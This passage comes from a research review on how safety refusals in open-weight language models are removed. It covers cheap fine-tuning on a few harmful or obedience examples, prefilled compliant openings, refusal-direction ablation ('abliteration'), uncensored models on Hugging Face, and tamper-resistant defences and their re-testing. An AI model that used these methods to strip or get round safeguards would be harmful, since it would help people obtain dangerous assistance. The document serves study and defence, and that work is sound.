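| 2023 | Llama 2-Chat 13B | about $160 | Gade and colleagues |
| 2023 | Llama 2-Chat 70B | under $200, including data | Lermen and colleagues |
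| 2024 | Llama 3 8B | under $0.50 | Volkov |
| 2024 | Llama 3 70B | under $2.50 | Volkov |
| 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | under $500, plus about ten hours' work | Nexairi Mentis |
| 2026 | GLM-5.3 | about $1,200 | Vonk |

These prices aren't directly comparable, because some are upper limits and others are estimates, the teams aimed at different refusal rates, and Volkov reused data that others had already paid for. They do indicate that an individual could afford to remove refusals at every model size so far. A thousand dollars will deter some people who would have tried a free method, but it's trivial for a criminal group.

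Attackers often don't have to pay even that. Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. In 2023, Gade had no time to fine-tune Falcon-180B, then the largest open-weight model, but got harmful answers from it by changing the prompt.

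When the US standards agency NIST evaluated the previous model, GLM-5.2, it found signs that the model resisted jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. But it added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist jailbreak prompts well.

The capabilities of open-weight models have changed far more than the price of removing their refusals. Gade and colleagues expected the worst uses of Llama 2 to be phishing, harassment and disinformation. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 built a complete working exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders because of its hacking ability, succeeded 56 times.

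## Why a small amount of training is enough

Meta's safety training used thousands of demonstrations and many human comparisons, yet Yang and colleagues undid it with a hundred examples. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why so few examples were enough, and these differ in what they predict about subjects and languages missing from the training data.

### Ten examples

The smallest successful training set in the October 2023 papers had ten examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on it: the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its API. They tested each model with 330 harmful instructions that were not in the training data, 30 in each of 11 categories prohibited by Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harm, and the table gives the percentage of answers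 that got the top score.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2-Chat 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 10 harmful examples | 88.8 | 50.0 |
| 50 harmful examples | 87.0 | 80.3 |
| 100 harmful examples | 91.8 | 80.0 |

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. The ten-example run on Llama 2-Chat updated the weights only five times. OpenAI's screening of customers' training data flagged none of the hundred harmful examples. The team told OpenAI about the results before publishing them.

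A second experiment used ten harmless examples to train the model to act as an assistant that puts obedience first. The share of harmful answers rose from zero to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and to as much as 72.1% for Llama 2-Chat. Because the fine-tuning examples contained nothing harmful, the content of those answers must have come from earlier training.

### Knowledge that was already there

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. Most of the team worked at Meta, and the paper appeared two months before Llama 2.

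"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the idea by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter base model on just 1,000 examples. In 43% of cases, people rated the model's answers as good as GPT-4's or better. Only 13 of the examples showed the model declining all or part of a request, yet it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, though to only six of the ten with malicious intent. If 13 examples can teach a model to refuse much of the time, it is less surprising that fine-tuning on ten can remove its refusals.

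The hypothesis is too strong as a claim about all training after pretraining. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that a model learns the style of a task within about 100 examples, but its reasoning keeps improving with more data. The hypothesis does seem to fit refusal. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), superficial changes to a base model reproduced a chat model's safety behaviour, but not its results in mathematics or truthfulness.

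Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the idea measurable. They define the complexity of a task $T$, for someone who already has a model with weights $\theta$, as

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

Here $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model, $\mathrm{len}(P)$ is its length in bits, and $\delta$ is the score it must reach. Any training data the program needs counts toward its length. For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance.

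They measured mathematics, translation and instruction following, but not the removal of refusals. The ten-example result still allows a rough estimate. If each question and answer together ran to 2,000 characters, the ten examples would take up 20 kilobytes, about 1/700,000 the size of the 7-billion-parameter model's weights at 16 bits each. That data plus a short training script is an upper limit on the amount of data and code needed to make Llama 2-Chat answer half of the harmful instructions.

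Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found that base models typically needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to approach their best scores, while models with further training needed far smaller ones. This supports Gade's reply to the critics of BadLlama, which was that a chat model is a better starting point than a base model.

So the superficial account explains what an attacker doesn't have to teach. It doesn't identify what changes inside the model when refusals disappear.

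### The first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues found that Llama 2-Chat 7B opened 96.1% of its answers to the 330 instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They argue that safety training mostly changes these opening words, and call the result shallow safety alignment. The chance of a harmful answer is roughly a product of two terms:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = P(\text{compliant opening}) \times P(\text{harmful continuation} \mid \text{compliant opening})$$

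Suppose the two terms are 0.8 and 0.9 in a base model, so their product is 0.72. If safety training lowers only the first term, to 0.001, the product falls to 0.0009 and the model looks very safe. But the second term is still 0.9, so an attacker only has to raise the first.

Ordinary safety training teaches a model little beyond opening with a refusal. Annotators don't write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the chat model's own answers, and once these nearly always open with a refusal, there is rarely a harmful opening to penalise.

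The team compared the next-token predictions of the base and chat models along the text of harmful answers, and found large differences over the first few tokens and much smaller ones later. When they fine-tuned the chat model on a hundred harmful examples, the loss was highest and the predictions changed most at the same early positions. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. This part of the evidence is correlational, so it doesn't establish that the changes at the early positions caused the model to stop refusing.

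The team also supplied the opening words of the models' answers, which gives better evidence of cause. Starting the base model's answers with a refusal cut its share of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the refusal's wording. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time.

The most direct test repeated the harmful fine-tuning with a heavy penalty for changing the model's predictions for the first five tokens, and a light one for later tokens. Only 4.6% of answers were then harmful, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. With the light penalty on every token, the figure was 86.2%, so protecting the opening made the difference. (The heavy penalty worked this well only if training also began with small updates. Otherwise 29.1% of answers were harmful.)

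Shallowness can't be the whole explanation. The same team trained a version of Llama 2-Chat to return to a refusal even after a harmful start. Supplying five harmful tokens then produced harmful answers only 2.8% of the time, but fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples still raised the rate to 55.2%. The deeper training made refusals harder to remove, but it wouldn't hinder a determined attacker much.

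Safety training does not have to be shallow. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), changing the order of the training material made a model suppress unsafe text about three times as strongly, and most of the improvement persisted well past the opening words. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models' internal activity distinguishes harmful text more clearly as an answer gets longer. That finding is correlational, but it suggests that a model can still detect harmful text after it has stopped acting on that information.

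### A small part of the network

Another explanation is that refusal depends on so little of the network that a small change can disable it. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2-Chat for weights that mattered for refusing but not for ordinary tasks. About 3% of the weights fit this description. Removing them from the 7B model raised its compliance with harmful requests from zero to over 90%, while its average accuracy on six ability tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that suppressing one pattern in a chat model's internal activity largely stopped the model from refusing, and that adding the pattern made it refuse harmless requests.

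Both findings are causal, because the researchers changed something inside the model and refusals disappeared. They show that such changes can remove refusals, but not that fine-tuning removes them in the same way. Wei and colleagues tested whether it does by freezing the weights most important to safety and then fine-tuning the 7B model on harmless examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse afterward.

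| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 19% | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 48% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing weights helped against fine-tuning on ten examples but hardly at all against a hundred, even with two thirds of the weights frozen. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original mechanism. They counted refusals by phrase matching, so the percentages may be too high, but that wouldn't explain why freezing made so little difference. Localisation is therefore a poor explanation of why fine-tuning works, although it explains well why editing the weights does.

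It is also unclear whether any part of the network is used only for refusal. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) examined the directions in which safety training had changed the weights most in five Llama and Qwen models. Further training along those directions had unusually strong effects, making the models more harmful when the data was harmful and better at mathematics when the data was mathematical. When they fine-tuned on a mixture with 20% harmful data and removed those directions from the resulting weight changes, harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together.

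The two results are compatible. A few weights can be necessary for refusal without being a separate safety mechanism. Wei's team found that removing the weights most important to safety, including those that ordinary tasks also needed, cut accuracy to about 35%. Work reviewed in *Minionese* (2026) also complicates the idea that a single direction controls refusal. One team found families of directions that control it, and another found that recognising a harmful request and refusing it are separable.

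### Loss of refusals after harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues also fine-tuned their two models on popular datasets created without harmful intent. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images. The table shows the percentage of answers with the highest harm score before and after training. The percentages before training vary because each dataset came with its own system prompt.

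| Dataset | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2-Chat 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0.0 → 18.8 |

These losses are much smaller than those from ten harmful examples, but a company customising a chatbot could cause them without noticing. The team suggested two possible causes but didn't test either. One was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses something it learned earlier while learning something new. The other was a conflict between being helpful and being harmless.

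In later experiments by Qi, Panda and colleagues, most of the loss of refusals came almost at once. After ten updates on a database-query dataset, 13.6% of answers were harmful, compared with 14.9% after more than 600. For a dataset of conversation summaries, the corresponding figures were 22.1% and 25.5%. If gradual forgetting were the cause, refusals should have worn away more steadily as training went on.

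They again suspect that the opening words are the cause. Llama 2-Chat assigns a very high probability to starting ordinary answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help", but the answers in the new datasets omit them. The mismatch produces large early updates, which may also disturb the openings of refusals. In support of this, starting with smaller updates reduced the final share of harmful answers from 15.4% to 3.3% on the first dataset and from 23.4% to 3.8% on the second. With a hundred harmful examples, the share stayed at about 89%. Smaller early updates can apparently prevent much of the accidental loss of refusals, but deliberate removal doesn't depend on large early updates.

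Training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety much more than the 2023 figures suggest. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained every weight of Llama 3.1 8B on a hundred Alpaca examples, and its share of unsafe answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. In a version with a little extra safety training, the share rose from zero to 85.7%. *When Safety Routing Breaks* describes the loss of general ability as mild, but Llama's MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, and after 5,000 examples it was 28.0%, barely better than guessing, so the training was damaging the model in general. The result for Qwen 2.5 7B is more informative, because its share of unsafe answers reached 63.6% while its MMLU score fell by less than five points.

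The runs with LoRA adapters look more like gradual forgetting. Llama gave unsafe answers 2.4% of the time after training on a hundred harmless examples and 44.8% of the time after 5,000, while its MMLU score fell by only about three points. Refusals may therefore weaken through two processes, a sudden disturbance when training is aggressive and gradual forgetting when it is long.

Guo and colleagues argue that the early loss doesn't erase what the model learned about refusing, but lets a stronger tendency to comply override it. They offer several pieces of evidence:

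- A signal favouring refusal still builds up across the layers of the fine-tuned model, but a signal favouring compliance overtakes it. This is correlational.
- Copying the final layer's internal state from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is an intervention, but a weak one. The final layer's state almost fully determines the next token, so copying it comes close to copying the answer.
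- Training on ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero. But Zhou's team taught a base model to refuse with 13 examples, so quick recovery doesn't require anything to have survived.
- Supplying the first words of a refusal cut unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in one model. The same trick works on base models that never had safety training.

The override account is plausible, but its support is mostly correlational. The ten-example recovery is better evidence against a rival theory. According to *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), Ji and colleagues (2025) argue that aligned models are elastic and revert toward their pretraining behaviour because pretraining used so much more data. If that were the main reason refusals are fragile, restoring them should be much harder than removing them.

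There is also a puzzle about why harmless training affects refusals at all. If refusal depends on a few directions among billions, a change made for an unrelated purpose should almost entirely miss them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical answer. In their model, training may start out avoiding the sensitive directions, but the curvature of the loss bends its path toward them. The distance travelled along those directions after time $t$ grows at least in proportion to $\gamma t^2$, and the harm to safety grows with the square of that distance:

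$$\text{safety loss} \gtrsim \lambda\,(\gamma t^2)^2 = \lambda\gamma^2 t^4$$

$\lambda$ measures how sharply safety worsens along those directions, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the new task pulls training into them. Doubling the training time multiplies this lower bound by 16.

The theorem applies only to the early part of training and depends on assumptions, including that the starting model is already as safe as its developer intended. In the experiments by Qi, Panda and colleagues, most of the loss of safety came within ten updates and little followed, so the early part may be very short. The theorem also doesn't cover harmful examples, which directly train the model not to refuse from the first update.

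### New subjects and other languages

The accounts make different predictions about what happens outside the training data.

| Account | Subjects not in the data | Languages not in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Superficial alignment | Refusals disappear wherever the model has the knowledge to answer | The same, in any language the model writes well |
| Shallow safety training | Refusals disappear, because they open alike on every subject | Refusals partly survive, because they open with different words |
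| Localised refusal | Refusals disappear together if subjects share one mechanism | The same, if languages share it |
| Forgetting | Uneven loss | Uneven loss |

When refusals are removed deliberately, the evidence from different subjects favours the first three explanations. Yang and colleagues' models complied with requests in categories missing from their training data, and the obedience examples had no harmful subject. The copyright requests in the 70B study were at most a partial exception. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 11 kinds of refusal and found that each had its own pattern of internal activity on top of a shared core. That would explain why nearly all refusals disappear together while those in a few categories last a little longer, as refusals of hate speech did in BadLlama.

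The results of fine-tuning on harmless data fit the last row better. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that this training weakened refusals about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning most, in both models and across datasets. They suspect that the safety data or the pretraining text covered some subjects better than others.

Refusals in other languages are a harder test for the shallow account. In experiments by Poppi and colleagues, fine-tuning on English examples also weakened refusals in other languages, and the models could still answer multilingual knowledge questions. English examples contain no Chinese or French openings, so if fine-tuning changed only the probabilities of particular words, refusals in those languages should mostly have survived. Something that the languages share must therefore influence the choice of opening.

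Studies of models' internal activity also suggest that refusals in different languages share a mechanism. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested whether a pattern linked to refusal in one language also controls refusals in others, and found that it does for languages with good safety training. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that patterns taken from English and Belarusian worked broadly, but those from Bashkir and Tajik, where the model's safety training had worked poorly, had little effect in any language. Both papers tested causally for a shared mechanism, but they did not test what fine-tuning does to it.

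Results vary much more when the training data is harmless. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers Llama, Qwen and Gemma models trained on the same harmless material in nine languages. Compliance with harmful requests rose as much as fourfold for some combinations of training and test language, and general ability scores did not reveal the increase. Some models instead became too quick to refuse. A developer who tests only in English could therefore miss a change in either direction.

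## Unrestricted models released to the public

Gade and colleagues never released BadLlama, its training data or their method, because they feared misuse. By then other people had published versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon without guardrails, including a version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. BadLlama was more compliant than the best-known public alternative, but anyone who wanted an unrestricted model could already download one. Gade's team predicted that developers would keep publishing such versions as open-weight models became more capable, and developers did.

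### Two starting points

WizardLM-uncensored, the public model that Gade's team compared with BadLlama, started from a base model, which had no safety training to undo. Its maker, the former Microsoft engineer Eric Hartford, describes the idea in a 2023 blog post (Hartford, in *Uncensored Models*). Many early open chat models were trained on ChatGPT's answers, so they picked up its refusals too. Hartford deleted refusals, and answers he considered biased, from one such set of conversations and trained the base model on the rest.

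Filtering of this kind does not remove all of a model's caution. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI* reports that when a reporter asked one of Hartford's later models about suicide, it first gave a warning and a helpline number, and answered only when the reporter insisted.

The other route is to remove the refusals from a finished chat model, either by fine-tuning it, as the October 2023 teams did, or by editing its weights without any training, which hobbyists call "abliteration". WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report from the US broadcaster NPR, cites research showing that by May 2026 abliterated models outnumbered those made by other methods on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models.

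A tool that automates the editing probably explains much of the recent growth. The security company 10a Labs tracked newly altered models from January 2024 to March 2026, excluding repackaged copies. Its report, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), gives a rate of about 89 a month before the tool appeared in November 2025 and about 338 a month afterward. The tool produced more than half of the new models in early 2026.

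People who fine-tune unrestricted models for release mostly use adapters, as Lermen and colleagues did for the 70B model. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 562 unrestricted models whose makers stated their training method. Of these, 523 used LoRA or a similar low-compute method, and 27 used full-parameter fine-tuning. This doesn't show that the makers learned the method from the 70B study, since LoRA was already the standard way to customise a model with little compute.

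The published models are often less compliant than the ones in the research papers. Lin's team gave 55 harmful requests to a sample of 12 models made by each method. Training raised the share of requests answered from 21% to 78%, and abliteration raised it from 13% to 68%. The team detected refusals by phrase matching, so some of these answers may have been useless. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found similar rates using different requests and GPT-5 as the judge. On average, its 20 modified models complied 80% of the time, compared with 19% for the unmodified ones.

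### Why people make them

Hartford argues that a model trained on ChatGPT's answers inherits the values OpenAI chose, which he considers broadly American and politically liberal. He thinks every country, religion and party should be able to have its own model. He also thinks software on his own computer should obey him, as his toaster does, and he complains that refusals interfere with legitimate uses, such as writing a novel with a murderous villain or satisfying curiosity about how something dangerous works.

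Llama 2-Chat refused some harmless requests because they sounded dangerous, which gives some support to the complaint that refusals block legitimate uses. The argument that chatbots should reflect their users' values is weaker, because it supports models with different rules rather than models with none. A Catholic charity that wants a chatbot to reflect its beliefs presumably wants it to decline some requests.

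Hartford told 404 Media that he doesn't oppose alignment but thinks it should be left to whoever runs a service, who can add their own rules to an unrestricted model. That is reasonable for a charity or a company, which has a reputation to protect, but someone who runs the model alone at home has no such reason to add rules.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the automated tool, makes a more political argument. He told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, and that letting only the powerful have unrestricted models would "lock in power structures forever". He compares AI models to search engines, which criminals also use. According to WYSU, he is working to keep the tool available even if hosting platforms take down the models it produces.

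Hobbyists have had commercial backing since 2023, when the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the computing for Dolphin, one of Hartford's models. The firm said it wanted to support open-source developers so that they could work without pressure to make a profit. More recently, 10a Labs found a company that had commissioned an unrestricted model and sold access to it alongside mainstream ones.

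### How many there are

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published by the news site Transformer on 11 November 2026, reports that in July the platform had more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or similar. By November these included altered versions of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1, which are far more capable than Llama 2.

Other counts differ widely, mainly because they define the models differently.

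| Source | Date of count | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 2025 | 11,598 | Any model judged to lack safeguards, including base models that never had any |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Models found by keywords, including "roleplay" |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 | Altered models, repackaged copies, merged models and harmful datasets |
| WYSU | May 2026 | over 6,000 | Abliterated models only |
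| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | over 6,500 | Models with certain tags |

These figures don't establish a trend. The best evidence of growth is NPR's count of abliterated models alone, which rose from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000.

Most entries are also copies. 10a Labs found 3,471 altered models and 8,164 compressed versions of them, which other people had made to run on home computers. If the July count had the same mix, it would contain only about 1,900 distinct altered models. Many of these would be different edits of the same few models, since Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are by far the most popular starting points.

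These 6,500 models are also a tiny part of what Hugging Face hosts. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a scan in late November 2026 covered 3.27 million public models, which would make their share about 0.2%. But the share matters little for misuse, because a person needs only one model that works.

### What Hugging Face prohibits and removes

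In the copy kept by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks platforms' terms, Hugging Face's content policy bans content designed to damage systems, gain unauthorised access to them or generate malicious code. The company can also act case by case against material outside its listed categories, according to another ConductAtlas entry.

None of those clauses clearly covers a model that answers everything. Stokel-Walker points out that someone can remove a model's safeguards without designing it for attacks. The policy also grew out of a different concern. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* centres on consent, both to what users see on the site and to how others depict them. That principle suits sexual images of real people much better than a text model that someone downloads and uses in private.

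In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found others still online that their makers also promoted for attacks, including one whose makers claimed to have tested it by generating ransomware. The removal may therefore not be explained by the model's stated purpose alone. The account behind the removed model still offered another unrestricted GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting some conditions. Stokel-Walker asked Hugging Face why it had removed one model and not the others, and the company didn't respond.

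Enforcement may be uneven partly because of how Hugging Face finds violations. Lin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the platform acted only when users reported a model. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, reporting a model opens a public discussion. With thousands of similar models online, relying on reports could easily lead the platform to remove a model that attracted attention and leave its equivalents up.

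Lin's team also reports that Hugging Face had flagged 16.5% of the unrestricted models as violating its policy. This seems to be a misreading, because the flag is a "Not For All Audiences" label, which a model can carry while complying with the policy. Hugging Face describes the label as a way to spare people violent or sexual content they didn't ask for.

Removing an original model does little once compressed copies are in other accounts and on other sites. Lin's team found a third of its models on at least one of five other platforms. Acting against the people who make the copies might achieve more, since three accounts produced 52% of the compressed versions in 10a Labs' data. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models, but 10a Labs says that copies persist elsewhere. Removals may still make these models harder for casual users to find, but no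 study has measured that effect.

### Downloads and applications

Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of the 8,608 models, slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single popular version of Qwen. The number of people who downloaded them is unknown, because Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user and a program may fetch the same model again each time it starts on a new cloud machine. The total also excludes downloads from other sites.

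The more than 19 million downloads that Lin and colleagues report for one unrestricted model in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* are a misleading measure of demand for altered models. The model was Mistral 7B, a base model that its developer released without safeguards, and people download base models for many reasons, mostly to build on them. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) gives a better idea of demand for altered models. In September 2024, an uncensored variant of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had 1,257 downloads, while Meta's own chat version had 627,494. This is only one variant of an old model, though, and others may have been more popular.

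Published software gives a little more evidence of how people use these models. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended one, and classed 25% of them as explicitly malicious. Lin and colleagues had earlier examined 229 such projects and considered most benign. They classed only 14 (6%) as malicious, and all 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling.

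The gap could reflect a real change, since new projects appeared about five times as often in late 2025 as in mid-2024, but the studies also used different methods. Two security professionals reviewed Lin's projects by hand, whereas 10a Labs relied on a language model and didn't check its accuracy against human judgments. 10a Labs also counted content that exploits the absence of guardrails as "malicious", which could apply to much adult fiction. Only nine of its 1,643 projects were dedicated malware generators. The 25% figure is therefore weak evidence about crime, and neither study shows whether anyone used the software to harm someone.

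### Legitimate uses and documented misuse

Unrestricted models have some documented legitimate uses. Souly and colleagues used Dolphin in their comparison of scoring methods. Experts interviewed by NPR said security researchers can use such models to investigate vulnerabilities, and police to simulate terrorist attacks.

*Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the Transformer report, gives Weidmann's view that most demand for unrestricted models comes from legitimate research. The makers' own descriptions of their models suggest otherwise. In Lin's data, 3,446 of the 11,598 models were for sexual role-play, while 413 were for offensive cybersecurity, a category that includes work by professional testers. Sexual role-play between an adult and a chatbot is generally lawful, so Weidmann could be wrong about research but right that most users do no harm.

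There is some evidence of serious misuse, but not much. Lin and colleagues searched three crime forums and found 32 listings that involved unrestricted models. Most of the listings advertised applications built on these models, and in the rest experienced users explained how to set up a private substitute for paid criminal chatbots. The team also describes a commercial role-play service, running on two versions of Dolphin, that reportedly hosted prompts involving child sexual abuse. The service prohibited such material, but some users got around its rules. Among the cases in these studies, this one comes closest to documented harmful use of an unrestricted model.

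NPR's examples are mostly self-reported. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended Weidmann's tool to a user who wanted to make scam calls. These posts show interest and perhaps intent, but NPR doesn't link either post to an attack or a fraud.

Stokel-Walker writes that the dangers "aren't hypothetical", and cites Anthropic's tests of how well GLM-5.3 writes browser exploits. Those tests are good evidence of the model's abilities in a laboratory, but they don't show that anyone has used an unrestricted version to break into a real system.

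Some confirmed malicious activity targets the people who download these models. In November 2026 a security researcher found two models labelled "uncensored" on Hugging Face whose files hid a Windows trojan that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. These two and three other malicious models were downloaded a total of 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them. Faisal doesn't report how many computers were infected, if any.

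A letter to Hugging Face published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cites stronger evidence about a different technology, image editing. Testers found that seven of nine highly ranked image-editing tools on the platform would readily undress a clothed woman in a photograph. These tools cause harm much more directly, because the image itself violates the person in it, whereas text instructions harm someone only if a person acts on them.

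The lack of confirmed cases is only weakly reassuring. Nobody can monitor a model running on a private computer, so investigators would usually learn of its role only if they seized the computer or the user told them. Even then, they would have to ask whether an ordinary chatbot would have given the same help, because, as WYSU notes, people have used mainstream chatbots with guardrails to plan mass violence.

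## Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Some researchers have tried to stop people from making unrestricted models by improving tamper resistance, which is how well a safeguard survives further training by someone who has the weights. Llama 2-Chat's refusals had almost no tamper resistance.

Two of the protections that Yang and colleagues suggested in 2023, filtering the training data and adversarial training (training a model against simulated attacks), became serious research programmes. Their third suggestion, the self-destructing model, came from Peter Henderson and colleagues and was an early form of adversarial training. Henderson's team worked with BERT-style models, which mostly classify text and don't write it. Their method, which doesn't literally destroy anything in the model, searches for starting weights from which the model would be bad at learning a chosen harmful task,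 however an attacker trained it.

Lermen and colleagues noted that Henderson's method needs a lot of computation and might not carry over to general language models, and that filtering doesn't help when the same knowledge has both good and bad uses. They knew of no technique that could provably remove a dangerous ability without damaging the rest of the model. As a more modest goal, they suggested a guarantee that a model resists LoRA adapters up to a certain rank.

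### Training against simulated retraining

The best-known attempt to bring Henderson's idea to chat models is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, then runs a loop. The program fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measures how unsafe the copy has become. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next copy will come out safer. In symbols, the developer looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

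$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $a(\theta)$ is the set of weights after a simulated attack $a$, and $\mathbb{E}_a$ is the average over many such attacks. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is high when the attacked copy is unsafe, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is high when the original has lost ordinary abilities, and the two $\lambda$s set how much each term counts.

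The first term is hard to minimise exactly, because that requires tracing how each starting weight affects all 64 steps of the attack. The team instead wrote the attacked weights as $\theta + \Delta$ and, as an approximation, treated $\Delta$ as a constant. They then worked out which change would make the attacked copy safer and applied it to $\theta$.

Tamirisa's team also had to choose how to define "unsafe" during training. Henderson's team had tried to keep the attacker's loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa's team did this, the model learned to make the loss rise sharply in the attacker's first few steps, but the loss then fell and the attack succeeded. They got better results by training the attacked copy to spread its predictions evenly over many possible next words whenever it continued a hazardous text. The simulated attacker then made no progress at any point.

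The main experiments tried to remove knowledge from Llama 3 8B and measured the result with the multiple-choice WMDP questions. The team attacked the protected models in up to 26 ways, mostly with 500 steps of fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 25. General ability is the MMLU score, excluding subjects related to the removed knowledge.

| Subject | WMDP, no defence | WMDP, TAR before attacks | WMDP, TAR after attacks (average) | General ability, no defence → TAR |
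|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

The best competing method scored 61.3% on biosecurity after the attacks, so TAR looked like a large advance, although it lowered general ability by more than 10 points on average.

TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals, which the 2023 studies removed. After five kinds of fine-tuning attack, a version of TAR built to protect refusals complied with 63.9% of harmful requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. Its conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

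### What happened when outsiders repeated the tests

The first version of the TAR paper claimed that TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. RepNoise is a defence that scrambles a model's internal representation of harmful questions. Its developers reported that a protected Llama 2-Chat 7B still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on 10,000 harmful examples. Researchers at Princeton and Google, including Henderson, checked both claims.

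Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) report in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that the claims for both RepNoise and TAR depended heavily on the test conditions. For RepNoise, they used the developers' own model, code and data and changed only the order of the training examples, shuffling them differently in each of five runs. Under two of the three original training settings, the worst run left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one. They also repeated three of the attacks from the TAR paper five times each. Two of these had originally failed completely, but the most successful run of each brought biosecurity accuracy above 60%, close to the level of the undefended model.

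The original figures fell within the range of the new runs, so the developers had reported real results. But they should have measured the worst case for the defender, because an attacker needs only one successful run. If a safeguard holds in 70% of runs, the chance that it holds in all five attempts by an attacker is $0.7^5$, or about 17%. An average over runs, like the one in the table above, does not show this risk.

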